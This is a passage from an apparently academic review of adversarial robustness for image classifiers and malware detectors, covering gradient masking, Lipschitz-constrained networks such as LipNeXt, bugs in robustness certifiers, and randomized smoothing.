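Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. None had a proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table compares some of the original claims with the new measurements, all for ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. Random resizing was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

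| Defence | Source of masking | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Staircase | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Staircase | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Many rounds | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone | None found | 45.8% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, although the 80% accuracy claimed for it would have been a great advance. The attack used during training worked poorly against the encoding's step-like function, so the network learned to resist only the weak attacks it was trained on.

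Adversarial training kept its claimed accuracy, even though gradient attacks fooled the network on many images, because that accuracy did not depend on attacks failing to optimise. Mądry and colleagues had also run every check for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, fails to transfer between threat models and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

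Testing practices then improved. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen defences they examined using only well-known techniques, with attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They contacted the team behind each defence, and all but one, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

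One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss stays almost flat and then jumps. The original paper reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over many points near each image, and reduced the accuracies to 0% and 0.16%. Here too, the defence had ruined the adversarial training it was meant to improve.

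Some of the thirteen defences failed for reasons other than gradient masking. In several cases, the original attack maximised a quantity that had little to do with fooling the defence, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Another defence was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time. A malware detector with that much randomness would eventually pass a malicious file if an attacker kept resubmitting it.

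Gonçalves and colleagues used a differentiable mask in their module instead of a top-k step, because k-Winners-Take-All had obfuscated gradients. But a differentiable function can still have misleading gradients, and the module's gain was much smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD.

### The self-ensemble dispute

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to match adversarial training without using it. The defence makes four copies of an image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives all four to the network at once. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected.

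The defence combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, because an ordinary average would let an attacker succeed by making one layer extremely confident in the wrong class. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. For each class, it takes the third-highest result across the layers, so no single layer can decide the outcome.

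Three of these self-ensembles combined reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the leading adversarially trained models. Light adversarial training raised the combined model's accuracy to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 images, so their standard error is about four percentage points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reasons to believe the result. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, and attacks on their model produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise. They also tried variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients".

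Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, disagreed. They found that CrossMax and the randomness both masked gradients. Their corrected evaluation trained single self-ensembles with the published code and attacked 100 test images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
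| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD using a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. The resulting images fooled the real defence, so the defence already had these errors. On the recognisable features, Zhang and colleagues point out that robust models often have interpretable gradients, but that such gradients do not make a model robust.

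The first version of this evaluation had a serious bug, which Fort (2025) documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty, so the near-zero accuracy first reported was invalid. With the correct budget and a stronger model that used all 54 layers, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100.

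Fort also argued that some successful attacks changed what the picture showed. At a lecture, he displayed attacked images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and most of the audience chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and published the corrected figures above. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Some of their altered images had recognisable features of the wrong class, but others did not.

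The corrected evidence favours Zhang and colleagues on the main question. If Fort's own preliminary figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of the original 48%, and a stronger attack could lower it further. Two pictures and a short list of labels are also thin evidence about human perception. Discarding invalid images would bring the CIFAR-10 result back up to 62% only if more than nine in ten of the model's errors came from such images. Still, Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger combined models behind the 72% and 78% claims, because those models had not been released.

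### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Each corresponds to something that should happen when an attack works properly:

- Attacks with many steps should beat one-step attacks. If they don't, the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this check in its own paper, with 80% accuracy under a white-box attack and 67% on images made to fool another network.
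- Success should reach 100% when the budget is large enough. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 still classified some handwritten digits correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey.
- Success should rise as the budget grows.
- Random guessing within the budget should not find errors that the gradient attack misses.

On the staircase, PGD started from the original file fails the third check because it stays at x = 0.57 whatever the budget. The black-box comparison is less reliable if the tester uses only transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

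Failing a check shows that the evaluation is unsound, but a defence can pass all five and still have a boundary close to the inputs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a defence, which adds learned amounts of noise inside a network. On 100 classes of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the same network without the defence. The paper recommends adding this test to the list, but warns that masking could still go undetected.

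Evaluators can also test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues used a published method that retrains a defence's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. The original attack on the self-ensemble passed this test only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness. An attack that passes can find the planted adversarial examples but may still miss others.

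### Automating the evaluation

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time, and many defences never get it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could do the work. Each agent received a defence's description and code, and had to produce images that fooled the defence. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time on 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the time on 51 implementations from real research code. The best agent on the real code reached 21%. These results are from early 2025, and current agents may do better.

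Messy research code is also hard for human evaluators to work with. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46 of them, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) automates a narrower part of the job. Its attacks search for the smallest change to each input that fools the model, which gives the model's accuracy at every budget instead of just one. If accuracy never falls to zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing. The method also selects combinations of attacks that work well for a given amount of computation. Under ℓ∞ budgets, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 held-out defences.

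Measuring how close each combination of attacks comes to the best result from the whole pool shows when adding more attacks from the pool would help. It doesn't show whether the pool itself is too weak. If gradient masking defeats every attack in the pool, the gap will be small and the defence will still look robust.

Talluri's AUTO-ART screens for gradient masking before running attacks that need a lot of compute. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked defences AUTO-ART missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a detector that passed.

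## Networks built so that their scores change slowly

If designers limit how fast a detector's score can change, they can prove that no change to a malicious file below a certain size will evade it. Testing the detector against every available attack can't prove this, because a new attack may still succeed. Suppose a malicious file scores 0.8 above the threshold, and no change of size ε can move the score by more than ε. An attacker then needs a change of at least 0.8 to evade the detector. This minimum applies to every attack, including those not yet invented, whether or not gradients help the attacker.

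The limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant. For a function F, it is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, with distances here in the ℓ2 norm. Brau and colleagues point out that the constant has to describe the scores and not the verdict. The verdict jumps as an input crosses the boundary, and no finite L can bound a jump.

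### From a margin to a certified radius

For a detector with a single score f and a threshold τ, an attack of size ε moves the score by at most L·ε. The attack can't change the detector's decision if L·ε is less than |f(x) − τ|, so the certified radius is |f(x) − τ| / L.

The Lipschitz constant of the linear detector with 1,000 weights of ±0.02 is the length of its weight vector, √(1,000 × 0.02²), or 0.6325. The malicious input that scored 0.8 therefore has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.8 / 0.6325 = 1.265. The attack that brought its score down to zero changed every feature by 0.04, and the ℓ2 length of that change is 0.04 × √1,000, also 1.265. The certified radius of a linear detector always equals the true distance to the boundary, while that of a neural network is usually smaller.

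Under this formula, lowering the threshold by 0.1 when L = 1 adds 0.1 to the certified radius of every file that the detector already flags, but it may also cause more false alarms. A certified detection rate is the share of malicious files that score at least L·ε above the threshold.

Image classifiers usually have one score per class, and the margin M is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Suppose an attack of size ε lowers the highest score by a and raises the runner-up by b. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the whole change in the scores, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L·ε. The gap closes by a + b, which is largest when a and b are equal. Each is then L·ε/√2, and the gap closes by √2·L·ε. The top class stays in front as long as this is less than M, which gives

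certified radius = M / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and top scores of 1.5 and 1.2, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.21. The defender needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network to compute the radius.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, a drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 (a 1-Lipschitz network) has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2 = 0.34. Although this margin is thirty times smaller, it gives more than three times the protection because it can't shrink faster than √2 per unit of distance.

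The comparison covers a single image, but if anything it favours the ResNet-56. The ResNet-56 has an error at a distance of 0.07 and may have a closer one in another direction. The 1-Lipschitz network has no error within 0.24, and its nearest one may be much further away.

### Multiplying the layers

When a neural network applies its layers in sequence, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If the first layer magnifies a change by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two together magnify it by at most 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector.

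Every ordinary network of this kind has a finite constant, but the product of the layers' constants can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two features and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4 and the certificate is a quarter of what the true constant would give. With 25 such pairs, the product exceeds 10¹⁵. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

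Designers avoid most of this waste by using orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof that such a matrix has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The squared length of Wx is xᵀWᵀWx, which equals xᵀx, the squared length of x. Because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every change, no layer stretches a direction that the next layer squeezes. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays at 1 for any number of these layers.

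Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- In the loss. Training adds a penalty proportional to the squared entries of WᵀW − I. This is simple, but the penalty competes with the classification loss and the weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the defender can't assume a constant of 1.
- In the parameterization. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal W.
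- In the optimizer. Training starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

(Randomized smoothing obtains a known Lipschitz constant without constraining any layer, by averaging a classifier's output over random noise.)

### One parameterization worked through

The Cayley transform is a formula of the second kind. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. For any square matrix θ, the difference B = θ − θᵀ has this property. The transform is

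W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹

Suppose training produces a θ with rows (0.3, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.2). Subtracting its transpose gives B with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then I + B/2 has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the inverse of I − B/2 is that same matrix divided by 1.25. Multiplying the two gives W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rows have length 1 and are at right angles, so W is orthogonal. If an attacker changes the first feature by 0.1, the layer's output changes by (0.06, −0.08), which also has length 0.1.

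Any other θ would also have given an orthogonal matrix, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ freely. However, Luo and colleagues note that the transform can't produce orthogonal matrices that exactly reverse some direction, such as a half-turn. The matrix exponential, I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 and so on, also turns a skew-symmetric B into an orthogonal matrix and can produce a half-turn, but in practice the sum has to stop after a finite number of terms.

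Once training ends, the defender can compute W once and store it, so a dense layer runs as fast as an unconstrained one. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image, are harder because the filter as a whole has to act as one very large orthogonal matrix. The Cayley method handles them by moving the image into the frequency domain and back in every layer. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) measured the slowdown on a ResNet-34 with images of 224 × 224 pixels. In batches of 128, the Cayley version took 4.3 times as long to train as the unconstrained network and 4.9 times as long to run. The paper's own scheme, AOC, builds an ordinary filter that is already orthogonal. It took 1.75 times as long to train, or 1.13 times with batches of 512, and 2–6% longer to run.

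### Sorting instead of ReLU

The activation functions between the matrices also need a constant of at most 1. ReLU, the usual choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and meets this requirement. But it discards any change to a number that stays negative, so the network's true slope is smaller than the bound of 1, and its margins are smaller than they could be.

GroupSort divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting preserves the vector's length. For example, (−3, 2) becomes (2, −3), which has the same length. Sorting still makes the network nonlinear, because the reordering depends on the input.

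The absolute value |x| shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. A first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has length |x|. Sorting puts the larger number first and gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A final layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) then gives |x|, with the full slope of 1. ReLU would instead set one number in the pair to zero. To work for both positive and negative x, a final layer whose weights have length 1 would then need equal weights on the two numbers, which gives |x|/2 and half the certified radius.

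According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks with constrained weights and GroupSort activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, while plain stacks of constrained ReLU layers can't represent |x| at full slope. Later work showed that ReLU regains this ability in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input.

### Why a constant of 1 is not enough

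Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz. The order of the scores stays the same, so the decision boundary doesn't move, and the network is exactly as accurate and as easy to fool as before.

If the ResNet-56 in the CIFAR-10 example had a constant of 103, dividing by it would reduce the margin from 10.2 to 0.099. The certified radius would be 0.099/√2, which is 0.07, the same distance at which the original network already failed. (Its real constant is unknown and may be much larger, which would make the certificate smaller still.)

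Networks built so that their scores change slowly can still learn complicated boundaries, contrary to a common objection. The constraint limits how steeply the score rises on either side of a boundary, but not the boundary's shape. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which a network can only do by memorising each image. The network therefore learned an intricate boundary despite the constraint, though not a sensible one, since the labels were random.

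The loss function determines how far the boundary lies from the training inputs. For a malicious input that scores s above the threshold, the logistic loss with a temperature T is ln(1 + e^(−T·s)), and most software sets T to 1. As s rises, the loss falls at a rate of T/(1 + e^(T·s)). With T = 1, this rate is 0.48 at s = 0.1 and still 0.27 at s = 1, so training keeps widening margins that are already wide, which sometimes worsens the results on difficult inputs. With T = 100, the rate is 100 for a misclassified input at s = −0.1 but only 0.005 for a correctly classified one at s = 0.1, so training concentrates on fixing errors and does little to widen margins.

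An unconstrained network can get the same effect as raising T by enlarging its weights until all its scores are high. The choice of T matters much more for a 1-Lipschitz network, which can't enlarge its weights this way. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default of T = 1 for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for poor accuracy. After adjusting the loss settings, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

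The hinge loss max(0, √2·L·ε − M) includes the target radius ε explicitly, where M is the margin of the correct class over the highest-scoring other class. For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the required margin is 0.20, so an image with a margin of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15, and an image with a margin of 0.3 has none. GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues, instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. If the extra class has the highest score, the network has no certificate at that radius, and a deployed system can reject the input. As in adversarial training, the defender of a malware detector can apply either method to malicious files alone.

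Training a detector only for large certificates can also make it inaccurate. Béthune and colleagues prove that the 1-Lipschitz score with the highest average certificate (counting errors as negative) has an error rate close to 50% on some pairs of completely separate classes. The average also doesn't determine the detector's threshold. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, raising every score by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, because the gains on malicious files cancel the losses on harmless ones. A detector that flags everything can therefore have the same average certificate as a useful one.

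Among the most accurate classifiers, the one with the largest certificates has a score equal to the distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its gradient points straight at the nearest adversarial example, so an attacker can find that example in one step. Unlike gradient masking, this makes the search easy, but the attack still fails if the nearest adversarial example lies outside the attacker's budget.

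*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* gives the clearest measurements of how much the loss settings matter. Each network below is 1-Lipschitz, and the certified column uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Dataset and loss settings | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tuned for accuracy | 91.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned for robustness | 74.0% | 64.3% |
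| ImageNet, tuned for accuracy | 68.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, tuned for robustness | 42.1% | 26.3% |

The ImageNet pair is the better comparison because both networks have 53.1 million weights, whereas on CIFAR-10 the robust network is 18 times larger than the other. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so 0% doesn't mean that attacks would succeed on every image. But the description "1-Lipschitz, with over 90% accuracy" could mislead a customer, because the network has no guarantee at this radius for any image.

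### LipNeXt

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz networks were small and performed poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion weights by enforcing the 1-Lipschitz constraint in the optimizer.

An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt converts the step into a small skew-symmetric matrix A and multiplies the weights by the exponential of A. This exponential is orthogonal, so its product with the orthogonal weights is too. Large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough. When the norm of A is below 0.05, the optimizer uses I + A + A²/2, and the first term it omits has a norm of at most about 0.00002. These errors still accumulate over thousands of steps, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch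 (a full pass through the training data).

LipNeXt also doesn't use convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel of an image, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry of +1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place, while orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Without the shifts, the network can't combine information from different parts of the image until its last step, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

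The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. AOL and BRONet are earlier 1-Lipschitz designs. The radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are ℓ2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
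| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Comparing the smaller LipNeXt with BRONet is the fairest test of the design, since the two are about the same size. LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest, and their clean accuracy is almost identical.

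Making the network four times larger without adding data raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues found in adversarial training. With generated images in the training set, doubling the network's size raised every accuracy figure. Clean accuracy still gained the most, rising by 4.5 points, while certified accuracy at each of the two larger radii rose by less than one point.

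On ImageNet, the researchers trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Weights | Target radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
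| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's reported improvements over earlier work are about 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. The 3-point gain is over a BRONet trained without generated images. LipNeXt, which also didn't use them, is only half a point better than the BRONet trained with them, and it has more than twenty times as many weights. The 8-point gain is over a network about forty times smaller. These results show that a very large 1-Lipschitz network can be trained, which had not been done with earlier designs, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the new layers.

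It also trains quickly for its size. On the same hardware, the version with one billion weights took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million weights.

Hu and colleagues studied network size more systematically on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at radius 1. With 32 layers, making each layer four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each doubling of the width helped. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but the gains then levelled off, with 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128. Hu and colleagues describe their gains as non-saturating, which fits the results for width but not for depth.

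### Attention has no fixed bound

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't use this method without modification. Their attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens. The output therefore becomes more sensitive as the size of the input grows.

Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, x and z, and every matrix in the layer is the number 1. The new value of the first token is a mixture of x and z, where the share of x is 1/(1 + e^(−x(x − z))). At x = 0, the rate at which this new value changes with x is 1/2 + z²/4, which is 25.5 when z is 10 and 2,500.5 when z is 100. The rate grows without limit as z grows, so no fixed L can bound it for every z.

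Researchers can replace the product with an operation whose rate of change can be bounded, but enforcing a low bound then greatly reduces accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text. With a modified form of attention and a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

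A certificate has to use a proven bound, and with one this large, even a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be useful. The bound almost certainly overstates the model's real sensitivity. On one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in this model, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

The ℓ2 distance is also hard to interpret for text, because an attacker changes characters and words rather than coordinates. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds how much each layer's output can change per edit, so that one run of a text classifier certifies its decision against up to some number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Edit distance is closer to what an attacker does, although paraphrasing a whole message takes far more edits than swapping a few characters.

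### One norm at a time

A radius in the ℓ2 norm offers limited protection against attackers with an ℓ∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, but the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results above is 0.42. That radius guarantees a stable prediction only for ℓ∞ budgets of up to just under two colour steps per value.

Designers can instead build networks with a Lipschitz bound in ℓ∞, but the resulting certificate would have the opposite weakness of not covering large changes to a few input features. A certified radius in either norm offers little protection against malware authors, who have no reason to keep their changes small.

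### When a certificate is false

The proof that gives the radius assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed certifier rounds its calculations and may contain bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo.

One flaw was a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Because the two changes cancel, the network behaved essentially the same, but the computed constants became tiny. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that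 radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. The test set has 10,000 images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

The second flaw was in the final check, which certified any input for which all classes had the same score. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for one, and the program will certify it at any radius. The third flaw was that when the weights were extremely small, the computed Lipschitz constant was rounded to zero, and dividing the margin by zero led the program to certify every input.

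The first and third flaws allow an attack that ordinary testing would not anticipate, in which a supplier publishes a detector whose weights make the customer's own certifier report robustness that the detector lacks. Running a strong attack as well as the certifier is an easy precaution, because a single adversarial example inside a certified radius proves the certificate false.

Even with the bugs fixed, GloRo and several other designs can certify too large a radius because they estimate the constants by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. Its estimate approaches the true spectral norm from below. For example, a matrix that doubles the first feature and leaves the second alone has a constant of 2. From the starting vector (0.1, 0.995), the first round gives an estimate of 1.01 and the fifth gives 1.78.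 Since the radius is the margin divided by the constant, stopping after the first round nearly doubles the radius. More rounds shrink the error, but the radius is too large whenever the estimate is below the true norm.

Tobler and colleagues instead use a method that approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early makes the certificates smaller but keeps them valid. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language that checks a mathematical proof of the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, computing the Lipschitz bounds once and then checking each output against them. It handles only dense ReLU networks, and they note that their verification does not cover some floating-point problems.

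LipNeXt doesn't use power iteration, but its certificates assume that every matrix is exactly orthogonal. It trains in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic throughout. Small deviations multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.004 instead of 1, the product would be 1.14, and the reported radii could be 14% too large. After training, a defender can guard against this by computing an upper bound on each layer's constant in high precision, with the exact weights that the detector will use.

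## Randomized smoothing and certified training

A 1-Lipschitz network gets its certificate from special layers, which limit what it can learn. Two other methods provide certificates for networks with ordinary layers. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input. Certified training changes the loss so the network learns scores that a verifier can bound.

### A vote over noisy copies

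Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base model, into a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. To classify an input x, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and takes the class that f chooses most often. The defender sets σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each feature.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move x to change the vote. If f chooses the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the smoothed classifier's decision can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

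R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base model flags 90% of the noisy copies of a generated image. Then pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. On an image with 3,072 colour values, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or 27.7, which is about 43 times the certified radius.

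### Why any base model will do

When an attacker moves x, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much.

To find the largest possible change, Cohen and colleagues asked which base model would lose the most votes, given only that it had a share pA before the move. With two classes, the answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's move. After a move of length d, it still gives the top class a share of

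Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 leaves 50%. Every other base model does at least as well, so 0.64 is safe for all of them. It is also the largest radius that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone, because the linear classifier really does fail just beyond it.

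The proof makes no assumptions about how f works, so the base model can be a transformer, whose attention layers have no fixed Lipschitz bound, or a set of decision trees with no useful gradients. Gradient masking can't inflate the radius, because the certificate doesn't rely on an attack failing. A base model that classifies noisy inputs poorly gets a small radius or none at all.

Cohen and colleagues also cite a later result that expresses smoothing as a Lipschitz bound. If the defender could measure the exact vote share and apply Φ⁻¹ to it, the score would have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. In the example, dividing the score of 1.28 by the constant of 2 again gives a radius of 0.64.

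### A guarantee with a stated confidence

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. The certification procedure has three steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and use the count for that class to compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the bound is above 0.5, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), using the bound for pA. Otherwise, abstain.

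The last formula is the earlier one with pB set to 1 − pA, its largest possible value.

The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

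A thousand times as much computation therefore enlarges the radius only about two and a half times.

With 99.9% confidence, each run has up to a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that is too large. A defender who certifies a million images a day would therefore issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average. Cutting the permitted failure rate to 0.001% would lower that average to at most ten, while reducing the largest radius in the table only from 1.91 to 1.84.

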